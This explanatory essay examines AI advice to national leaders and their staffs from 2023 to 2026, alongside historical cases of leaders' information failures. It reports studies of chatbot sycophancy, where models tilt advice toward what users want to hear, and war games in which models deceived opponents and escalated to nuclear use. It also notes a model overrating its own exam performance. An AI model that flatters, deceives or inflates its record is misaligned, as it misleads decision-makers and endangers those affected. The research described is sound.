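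India is a useful case because it remained a democracy throughout. In 1962 Nehru kept defence officials at a distance while he set up outposts along the disputed border with China. The officials doubted that India could hold the outposts, and China won the war that followed. In the 2001 and 2002 crisis with Pakistan, after India had created a National Security Council, its leaders avoided comparable mistakes. But India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons by then, which gave any Indian government a strong reason to be careful. Don Casler and Jost (2025) also examine how India's bureaucracy garbled the country's signals to other countries before and after the reforms. An adversary that hears different things from a minister and a general has to guess which one speaks for the government.

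Mastro has a more basic doubt about Jost's case studies, which suggest that officials had the right information and that the leader would have avoided the mistake by listening. In practice, officials work from incomplete evidence and disagree about what it means, and a leader can hear all of it and still fit it to what he already believes. The defence-college survey lends some support to this doubt. If most officials are as overconfident as those in Friedman's sample, consulting more of them will help only if they correct one another. Groups sometimes do this, but sometimes their members push one another toward more extreme views.

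The American case is the hardest for Jost to explain. He describes Lyndon Johnson's system as unusually fragmented for a stable democracy, with the main decisions made at informal Tuesday lunches, and thinks this left Johnson poorly informed before he escalated in Vietnam. That may be true of the decision to start bombing in early 1965, when officials had already seen the 1964 war games go badly. But poor information does not explain why Johnson kept sending troops after December 1965, when McNamara, the official he relied on most for the war, gave him a numerical forecast in person that a military solution had at best an even chance.

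## AI advice to leaders and their staffs, 2023 to December 2026

Lyndon Johnson got estimates of his odds from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, leaders have been able to get an estimate or a second opinion within seconds, without asking anyone who might leak the question. ChatGPT and its main American rivals (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok) are chatbots that run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to answer whatever a user writes. Most of these conversations are private, so the evidence about leaders' use of chatbots consists of a few anecdotes.

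### What Trump reportedly asked Grok

The best-known anecdote comes from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a Time magazine profile of President Donald Trump. An official who was present told Time that Trump met Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, in the Oval Office in December 2025 and spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized him the next month, and people celebrated in the streets. Unnamed officials told Time that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

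Nobody has published the conversation. The account relies on anonymous officials, and Bot Mutiny notes that Time's report included no response about it from the White House, Musk or xAI.

The attempt to obtain the records is better documented. On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to ask Trump whether he had sought Grok's advice on his official duties. They argued that official prompts from the president and his staff, and the chatbots' answers, belong to the United States and that the law requires the White House to keep them (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that they also requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, which neither confirms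 nor denies that the conversation took place. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) notes that Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair the two committees if their party won the House in November.

Raskin and Garcia's letter goes further than the evidence in saying that Trump had consulted Grok, but not Congress, on the military deployment. Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react, when he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. AFP notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

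If the account is accurate, Grok's forecast was correct but not very informative. "Many" Venezuelans could mean a tenth of them or nearly all, and most specialists on the country would have given a similar answer. Suppose an excellent adviser would get such a question right 95% of the time and a mediocre one 90%. If Grok was equally likely to be either, one correct answer raises the probability that it is excellent from 50% to only about 51%. The questions of who would govern afterwards and whether the army would fight were harder and mattered more to the decision.

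Trump also consulted Grok while its owner, Musk, was present. Raskin and Garcia pointed out that Musk had business interests in China, an ally of Maduro, and that his company had changed Grok in 2025 to make its answers less "politically correct". Soon after that change, Grok produced posts praising Hitler. A president can't easily tell whether someone has shaped an AI's answer, though none of this shows that anyone shaped the one about Venezuela.

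A president's prompts would be valuable to historians because they would record, with dates and in his own words, what he wanted to know before he gave an order. They would not show what he would have done without the answers.

### Ministers, aides and generals

Other cases have firmer evidence but mostly concern less important matters.

| User | Reported or confirmed use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
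| Donald Trump, December 2025 | Questions about his legacy and Venezuela | Unnamed officials |
| Peter Kyle, British technology secretary, 2025 | Why small firms were slow to adopt AI; which podcasts to appear on; definitions of scientific terms | Chat records released under freedom of information law |
| Ulf Kristersson, Swedish prime minister, 2025 | Second opinions | His own statement to a newspaper |
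| William Taylor, commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, 2025 | Help with thinking about decisions | His own statement to reporters |
| An aide to Andy Burnham, British prime minister, November 2026 | Comments on a drafted speech | Photographs; Downing Street confirmed the request |

The aide's case shows that even confirmed use of an AI tool may have no effect on what a leader says. A fellow passenger photographed the aide on a train on 13 November, before Burnham spoke in Cardiff, and the Mail on Sunday published the pictures. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that, according to the government, none of ChatGPT's suggestions appeared in the speech.

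Kyle's ChatGPT records are the best evidence, because anyone can read what he asked. His questions resemble those a minister might put to a junior researcher. His department said he did not use ChatGPT as a substitute for officials' advice.

Governments have published figures on the use of AI by ordinary staff. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel. More than a million people had used it by February 2026. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants using Microsoft's AI assistant estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. None of these figures measures whether staff gave ministers or commanders better advice.

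### The Chinese ship

AI can also influence leaders who don't use it themselves, through the work of their staffs. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the military immediately began planning. The report was wrong, and its author had used AI to prepare it. Officials discovered the mistake while American forces were getting ready to intercept the ship.

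The published accounts differ on how the cargo was misidentified. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story based on four anonymous sources, reports that an analyst misidentified it. Raskin and Garcia wrote that a chatbot misidentified it and the analyst relied on the chatbot. If they are right, this may be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. But the analyst may have had no other evidence, in which case the failure was not looking for any.

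Either way, people who could act on a bad analysis took it seriously. In 1941, by contrast, Stalin dismissed accurate warnings.

The military also uses AI to speed up decisions on targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in an army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. That speed may help them strike a moving target before it gets away, but it also leaves less time to notice a mistake, such as one about a ship's cargo.

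Raskin and Garcia also cited a Bloomberg investigation that partly blamed overreliance on AI for an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children. AFP treats this as an allegation and notes that neither incident proves that Grok played a role.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

No published study has measured the quality of a head of government's decisions with and without AI. Researchers have instead tested the models' answers, or how students, officers and members of the public respond to them. Answers are easiest to score in forecasting.

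The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which models estimate the probabilities of events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in their training data. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, adjusted for question difficulty. By extending the trend in model scores, it estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

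The 2025 results probably understate how well AI can forecast now, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Even in 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Many ForecastBench questions are about whether a published statistic, such as a share price or a temperature, will be higher on a later date. Models have plenty of past data for these questions, but a leader considering a military operation has few comparable cases. A machine's forecasts of what would happen under each option are as hard to score as the Canadian analysts' forecasts were. Officials may also ignore accurate forecasts, as they did with the US intelligence agencies' prediction market.

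Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI improves people's own forecasts by giving 991 people forecasting questions. Some could consult a model instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, and others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both of the stronger models improved people's accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group.

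Both assistants improved people's accuracy, which is encouraging, but oddly the one with bad instructions helped about as much as the one with good instructions. Perhaps it still supplied useful facts, or arguing with it made people think harder. One unusual question affected the result a good deal. Without it, the assistant with good instructions improved accuracy by 41% and the other by 29%. The experiment shows that the assistants improved participants' judgement about the probability of events, but it didn't test their decisions.

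### An oral examination at the Army War College

The US Army War College trains senior officers, who must pass an oral examination on its core courses. On 3 February 2026, a panel gave the examination to ChatGPT and Gemini by voice, and both earned an A-minus. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the trial that followed, in which three faculty panels examined four models.

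A student learns the 12 possible opening questions in advance and answers three of them, speaking for five minutes on each and then taking ten minutes of unscripted follow-up questions. Examiners grade how well the student integrates ideas from the courses, thinks strategically and communicates. The four models received the same rules but no course materials, and all passed after facing two or three questions each.

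| Model | Mean grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter grade | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 13 |

Boyce and colleagues found Claude's lead statistically significant, but their test treats each score as separate evidence. An examiner who liked a performance probably graded it generously in all three categories, so the sample is effectively smaller than the table suggests. The lead may still well be real, because it was consistent across panels.

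All eight examiners were volunteers who knew they were grading machines. Six thought the models were as good as the average graduating student or better. Examiners who frequently used AI tended to rate the models below average, and one who used it only occasionally found they exceeded expectations. A trial in which examiners graded anonymous transcripts from both students and models would be more convincing.

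The follow-up questions revealed faults that the average grades don't show. ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds, although the panel had asked for at least five minutes, and with one panel it kept returning to deterrence theory. It also described the joint process for approving weapons requirements as current, though the Pentagon had abolished it in August 2025, and cited course materials that it had never received. Gemini's answers got worse as the session went on. When the panel asked it to grade itself, it gave itself A, A and A-minus, while the faculty gave it B, B and B-plus.

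A leader relying on such an adviser would be most at risk from the confident errors, because only someone who already knew the subject would notice them. The examiners had chosen questions on which they could judge the answers, but a president asking about an unfamiliar country would be less able to do so.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that the examination measures strategic knowledge and does not reproduce the judgement that command requires. That seems right, but the same is true when colonels take it, because they can pass by explaining how to think about a campaign, without having to choose one and deal with the consequences.

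### Military plans in seconds

The US Air Force came closer to testing decisions in a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software proposed responses to military problems under time pressure. After one experiment in 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software had produced ten options in about ten seconds, while people took around 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options were unworkable, for example because they relied on sensors unsuited to the weather.

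The Air Force reported better results from a later round. It judged 97% of the best software's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options from people, who took about 19 minutes.

That comparison is probably too favorable to the software, because it compares the best of several programs with people in general. The figure for the best human team would presumably have been higher than 48%. Even so, the software improved notably between rounds, and at these speeds a commander could reject most of the options and still have a good one sooner.

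The options were solutions to problems that someone else had already defined, such as which aircraft to send against a target, and the experiment did not cover whether to attack the target at all. Operational researchers did similar work well in the Second World War.

### When advisers are wrong

A good tool can still lead to a bad decision if the user follows its wrong advice or ignores its correct advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

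Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or enemy. A supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier pictures, where people could check the advice themselves.

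| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, among trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for civilians. Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI than to a human analyst, so the experiment may have measured deference to advice in general more than special trust in machines.

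Training may explain the cadets' results, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to defer to an adviser. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but the adjustment may not fully account for how confident people felt. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, while the cadets took it in 2025.

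The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 civilians each saw five easier pictures and had an AI adviser for about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table of results. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 44% is therefore weak evidence that officers ignore good advice.

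Officers sometimes ignore correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Better models may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and its users catch half of the errors, leaving 10% of their decisions wrong. If a new version is wrong in only 5% of cases but users catch just a tenth of the errors, 4.5% of their decisions are wrong. The AI's error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the users' error rate has fallen by only a little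 more than half. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

Cadets are also far from senior command. Paul Lushenko, an army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the American war colleges in Carlisle and Newport, some of whom will advise political leaders. He showed them descriptions of imaginary AI systems and varied the features at random to estimate how much each one mattered. The officers' trust depended on a system's technical design, its expected effectiveness and the oversight of its use. These are sensible criteria, but the officers were describing how much they would trust a system, and people under pressure may behave differently. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed, yet some cadets followed wrong advice that they could have checked.

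### Advice that agrees with the user

AI advisers may tell leaders what they appear to want to hear, even though an AI has no career to protect, as a frightened official does. This tendency is called sycophancy. Companies encourage it when they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much.

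Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. They then had 1,604 people discuss a personal conflict with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

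Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 3,285 people that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased, so they are unlikely to correct for flattery on their own.

A chatbot that favors plans the leader likes can have a large effect on a decision even if it never states a falsehood. In the earlier example, an intervention has a 30% chance of success and is worth attempting only above 37.5%. Suppose the chatbot supports 90% of the plans that would succeed but also 70% of those that would fail, because the leader obviously likes them. Its support should raise the leader's estimate only to about 36%, which is still too low to intervene. A leader who takes the chatbot for an honest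 adviser that is right 80% of the time will put the chance at about 63% and intervene.

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people discussing quarrels and politics, and nobody has run the experiments on senior officials making decisions in their own field. A head of government has human advisers who may object, and can ask the model for the case against a plan. But the defence-college survey found that officials were already much too sure of themselves, and an agreeable chatbot would probably make that worse.

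### Simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI models each play eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, and the study had no human players for comparison.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were committed pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to the results. An adviser using such a simulation to predict how a foreign leader would act might therefore get much the same answer whoever the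 leader was.

Newer models are better at strategy but not clearly more cautious. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

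These results are alarming, but a game is a poor guide to what a model would advise. Nobody dies in a game, and a model told to play a rival power may try to win, as human players sometimes do. Payne also had no human players for comparison. If a president asked a model for advice, it might recommend talks, and the president could reject whatever it recommended.

A benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, comes closer to testing advice. Researchers there wrote 400 foreign policy scenarios and in 2025 asked seven models to choose between responses. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation considerably more often than others, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also often recommended milder action when the country deciding was China or Russia than when it was the United States or Britain.

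The researchers did not establish which recommendations were right, so the benchmark cannot show which model would give a leader the best advice. But the differences matter when government staff can choose among several models. Two aides who asked different chatbots about the same crisis could bring a president different recommendations, and either might think the AI's answer was neutral.

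## Which historical lessons carry over to AI advisers

No government has published a trial of AI advice on its own leaders, so people who forecast its effects reason largely from experience with earlier tools. Optimists think cheap expert analysis will help leaders see their situation more accurately. Pessimists think AI will make leaders more confident in what they already believe, or lead them to repeat the mistakes of Robert McNamara's Pentagon. Others expect familiar problems with training and organisation to matter more than the technology itself.

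### Cheap analysis

Some of the most detailed hopeful proposals are in *Design sketches* (2026), a paper by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes three tools that AI could soon make possible. The first would let an official type a question about the future in ordinary language. It would turn the question into several precise versions, look up how often similar things had happened, estimate probabilities, and explain how the precise versions might differ from what the official meant. The second would run a scenario hundreds of times, with AI playing the main actors and a "game master" deciding what followed from their moves. The third would analyse public information, so that anyone could click on a government's announcement and read about the government's likely motives.

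The forecasting tool addresses two faults of earlier platforms by fitting its questions to what the official wants to know and giving reasons for its forecasts. But the main problem with the US intelligence agencies' prediction market was that analysts gained nothing by citing it. Forethought expects the same problem with such tools, and writes that someone inside an organisation will have to risk their reputation to get them adopted. It also warns that past frequencies often help least with the most important questions, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until that year.

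A reader with experience of scenario planning raised another objection in reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a short version of the proposals. The reader argued that much of the benefit of scenario planning comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future, and that automation would remove this. The Sigma war games of 1964 suggest that getting them into a room is not enough, since senior officials saw bombing fail in the game and the United States bombed North Vietnam anyway.

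Harvard's Belfer Center raises the possibility that AI agents could give diplomats "a reliable sense of an adversary's thinking", but the evidence so far is discouraging. In one simulated crisis, models behaved much the same whether researchers described the players as pacifists or sociopaths.

AI advisers should help most where leaders now have little analysis. An American president already employs thousands of analysts, and Lyndon Johnson had plenty of studies of Vietnam. A mayor or the foreign minister of a small country may have almost no analysts, and Brazilian mayors acted on what they heard in a 45-minute talk about tax letters.

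### The leader's own assumptions

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, an essay for Time, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Her earlier research gives some reason for concern. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, she used 30,000 documents to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union's. She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid, personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons. According to Debenedetti's *Q&A* (2016), she also argues that leaders rely heavily on their meetings with one another and often ignore their experts' evaluations.

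A conversation with a chatbot is more like a meeting than a written estimate. If Yarhi-Milo is right that vivid impressions sway leaders, they may give a chatbot's answer more weight than an equally good report. That would make flattering answers more dangerous, but it might also get leaders to listen to accurate forecasts they would have ignored on paper.

Recognising an AI adviser's flattery only partly corrects for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, by the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026), models an AI that knows more than its user and is built to value both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. According to the abstract, reprinted on The Living Library, the AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can allow for the tilt, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts.

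The flattering chatbot in the earlier intervention example can cause both kinds of loss. Out of 100 plans, it supports 27 of the 30 that would succeed and 49 of the 70 that would fail. A leader who trusts it loses an average of 2.4 units per decision, because the total over 100 plans is 27 × 100 − 49 × 60 = −240. If the leader recognizes the flattery and stays out, the result is 0, but the leader misses the 15.6 units per decision that honest advice would have brought.

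In the same model, better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. A leader who has already read the officials' papers might therefore get more from a chatbot than one who uses it to avoid reading them.

### McNamara and the machine's score

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares McNamara's body count with the scoring in COA-GPT, an experimental planning system from the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander describes the mission in text and images, a language model proposes plans, and a simulation plays them out. A plan earns 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or taking key terrain and loses 10 when friendly units are lost or retreat. The system also counts casualties on each side.

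Gallitelli, an Italian army major, worries that the plan that kills the most enemies will score highest even when going around them would be better. Suppose one plan destroys six enemy units and loses two, while another loses none and takes a bridge, cutting the enemy's supplies. The first plan scores 40 points and the second 10. The score also leaves out the enemy's will to fight and what civilians think.

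Vietnam's body counts are only partly comparable to a simulation's. Units in Vietnam inflated their counts to please superiors, whereas a simulation can count simulated deaths exactly. The tendency to choose an easy measure does carry over, and distrusting the measure may not be enough to correct it. The army kept counting bodies even though, in a survey Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective way to measure success.

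Gallitelli also blames McNamara's approach for catastrophic results in Vietnam, but that oversimplifies the decision to fight, because Johnson escalated before most of McNamara's numbers existed. If AI follows the same pattern, bad scores will harm how officers fight a war more than a leader's decision to start one. Gallitelli still wants armies to use systems like COA-GPT under human judgement, because a staff usually has time to compare only two or three plans and COA-GPT can produce dozens.

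### An old article about computers

In 1960 Joseph Becker wrote an article about computers for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In *We Have Been Here Before*, published in the same journal, Malphurs (2026) had an AI model replace "computer" with "AI" in Becker's article, changing as little else as possible, to see which passages still made sense.

Becker's advice about organisations has held up well. He expected the changeover to take five to seven years, with trouble converting records, training staff and rearranging work, and he warned that computers were not "glamorous Aladdin's lamps". His passages on hardware now seem absurd. His statement that the machine does not think was a plain description in 1960 but is now disputed. He was too cautious about machine translation into smooth prose, which he wrote might be many years away.

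Malphurs concludes that the hardest questions have less to do with the machine than with the institution using it. He also gives four differences from 1960: anyone can use AI without a specialist, it spreads faster than institutions can absorb it, it does work that people once thought was safe from automation, and adversaries can use it to deceive.

The history of information tools mostly supports Malphurs's view of institutions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly argues that successful commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that may not exist in war. The telegraph also produced clearer gains for grain merchants than for governors. But Malphurs writes about an agency and its staff, and a president can ignore even perfectly trained analysts.

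### Collection: what nobody has recorded

Photographs could reveal an enemy's weapons but not its leader's decisions. AI can sort far more pictures and documents than people can, but it has the same limit because it can work only with what someone has recorded. A diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recalls learning through face-to-face conversations of a political undercurrent that didn't show in the data, early enough to warn State Department leaders to prepare for the effects of Brexit.

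AI also makes it easier to tamper with evidence from a distance. Officials in Xi'an had to go to the pollution sensors to put cotton in them, but a foreign government can publish large amounts of propaganda online that models are later trained on. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that Russian attacks already "deliberately manipulate AI training data".

Models can also share an error without sabotage. In the last week before Japan's election of February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party voters with different views should support. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports that the models overwhelmingly sent left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attributed this to the sources the models could access. Someone who checked one model against another would have found agreement and learned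 little from it. If three models each err independently 20% of the time, all three are wrong in under 1% of cases. If they make the same mistakes because they read the same sources, the figure could be close to 20%.

### Transmission: summaries and private conversations

In the foreign ministry Herbert Simon described, faster printers delivered more than anyone could read. AI could reduce the amount people have to read by turning 500 pages into two. But it also makes papers easy to write, so officials may send more of them.

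Any summary leaves things out. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot's answer can present some views as the consensus and omit others, for reasons its user may not understand. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, describes systems that rank findings partly by confidence, so that rare but dangerous possibilities never reach the commander. For example, if there is a 2% chance of an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm and a 60% chance of a border closure that would do 10, ranking by probability puts the closure first, even though the attack's expected harm is 20 units and the closure's is 6. Designers can choose to rank by expected harm instead. Human staff also lose information, as when the planners' 30% reached John F. Kennedy as "a fair chance".

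A bigger change is that a leader can question a chatbot with no official present. In the past, clerks enciphered a minister's telegrams and analysts interpreted his photographs, so officials usually knew what he was asking about. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need to be surrounded by a network that holds them to account. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects that an AI model will be built around the Oval Office and could change how presidents decide and what records they leave.

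A chatbot's privacy could improve one leader's decisions and worsen another's. In the earlier example of a leader who fears his officials, their advice cut his chance of failure from 60% to 40%. That was worth 4 units per crisis, but consulting them also created a political risk equal to a single loss of 5 units. Suppose a chatbot alone cuts the chance of failure to 50%, which is worth 2 units per crisis, at no political risk. A leader who expects one crisis would have excluded his officials anyway, so the chatbot helps him. A leader who expects two would have consulted them, for a net gain of 3 units (2 × 4 − 5). The chatbot alone gives him 4 units (2 × 2), so he stops consulting his officials and fails in 50% of crises instead of 40%.

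AI may also let leaders centralise more decisions. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limits. As with the telegraph, whether this improves decisions depends on who understands the problem better, the president or the person on the scene.

### Analysis: advice that explains itself

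McNamara's table of missile costs showed him which assumption to argue about but included no recommendation on what to buy. An AI adviser can produce such a table, recommend a missile and explain the choice in whatever terms the user finds easiest. This could help a prime minister who struggles with doubling times, since he can keep asking questions in private without embarrassment.

However, an AI adviser's explanation may not show where its answer came from. Bryson notes that when a chatbot names a source, the user has no reason to believe the answer came from that source, but can check whether the two agree. An expert interviewed in The Foreign Service Journal thinks AI's authoritative tone could make diplomats and defence attachés believe they have better information than they do.

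A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, so different agencies could get similar estimates and miss how uncertain those estimates are. In 1960 the American armed services disagreed widely about future Soviet missile numbers, which warned readers that nobody knew the answer. If all the services had used one model, they might have agreed on a number that was wrong by hundreds. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the loss of such differences "algorithmic monoculture".

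### Uptake: from ignored reports to reliance

Senior officers in Vietnam found the hamlet reports too bulky, and hardly anyone cited the prediction market. A chatbot has an advantage over both because the leader chose to ask it a question.

Much will depend on what leaders ask AI advisers. The Cipher Brief's *Declining Demand for Strategic Intelligence* argues that leaders now care less about an adversary's intentions than about its capabilities and where to find targets, citing the war with Iran and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. If that is right, leaders will often use AI to carry out their decisions but seldom to question them, much as officials used dashboards.

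According to the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fears instead that people in authority, perhaps including a president, will come to rely so much on a future ChatGPT that they cannot decide without it. Leaders have more often ignored good information tools than depended on them too much, but that history is a poor guide here because those tools seldom offered advice on any subject at any hour.

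### Action: speed on both sides

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, so twenty officers sharing the work could have spent about 29 minutes on each, though planners had presumably chosen many of the targets in advance. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its own version of the Maven targeting system fully operational in August 2026.

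When AI helps rival countries act faster, neither gains much of a lead, and both may have less time to notice a mistake. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that Britain is developing AI to plan negotiations and that researchers in Iran are also looking into AI for foreign policy.

Faster staff work could also give diplomats more time to negotiate. In July 1914 a 12-hour ultimatum left time for little more than one exchange of telegrams with new instructions. If AI had cut each exchange from nine hours to three, diplomats would have had time for four. But governments set their deadlines that month for military reasons, and a government that expects quick answers may set a shorter deadline.

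### Forecasts that could prove wrong

A lesson from history should imply predictions that people can check. The forecasts below are for the end of 2030. Their probabilities are rough judgements and assume that someone collects the evidence.

| Link | Forecast | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | AI improves forecasts of quantities, such as weapons built, more than forecasts of what rival leaders will decide | 75% | Scored forecasts of leaders' decisions improve just as much |
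| Collection | Where AI grades officials' reports, some officials write to please the grader | 90% | Independent checks find that high grades match real conditions |
| Transmission | Ministries that draft with AI send their ministers more pages | 70% | Page counts stay level or fall |
| Analysis | Officials who consult AI become more accurate but stay overconfident | 80% | About 90% of the statements they call 90% likely turn out to be true |
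| Analysis | Agencies that share a model disagree less, without a similar gain in accuracy | 65% | Their Brier scores improve as much as their disagreement shrinks |
| Uptake | AI changes how governments carry out policies more often than which policies they choose | 85% | Dated records show leaders regularly dropping announced policies after AI advice |
| Action | Governments with AI planning tools set shorter deadlines in crises | 50% | Deadlines are no shorter than in similar crises before 2023 |

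The forecast about overconfidence bears most directly on the dispute between optimists and pessimists. If officials who used AI became well calibrated, that would be strong evidence for Forethought's view and against Yarhi-Milo's. A defence college could test this cheaply by repeating the survey of NATO officials and giving a randomly chosen half of the participants an AI assistant.

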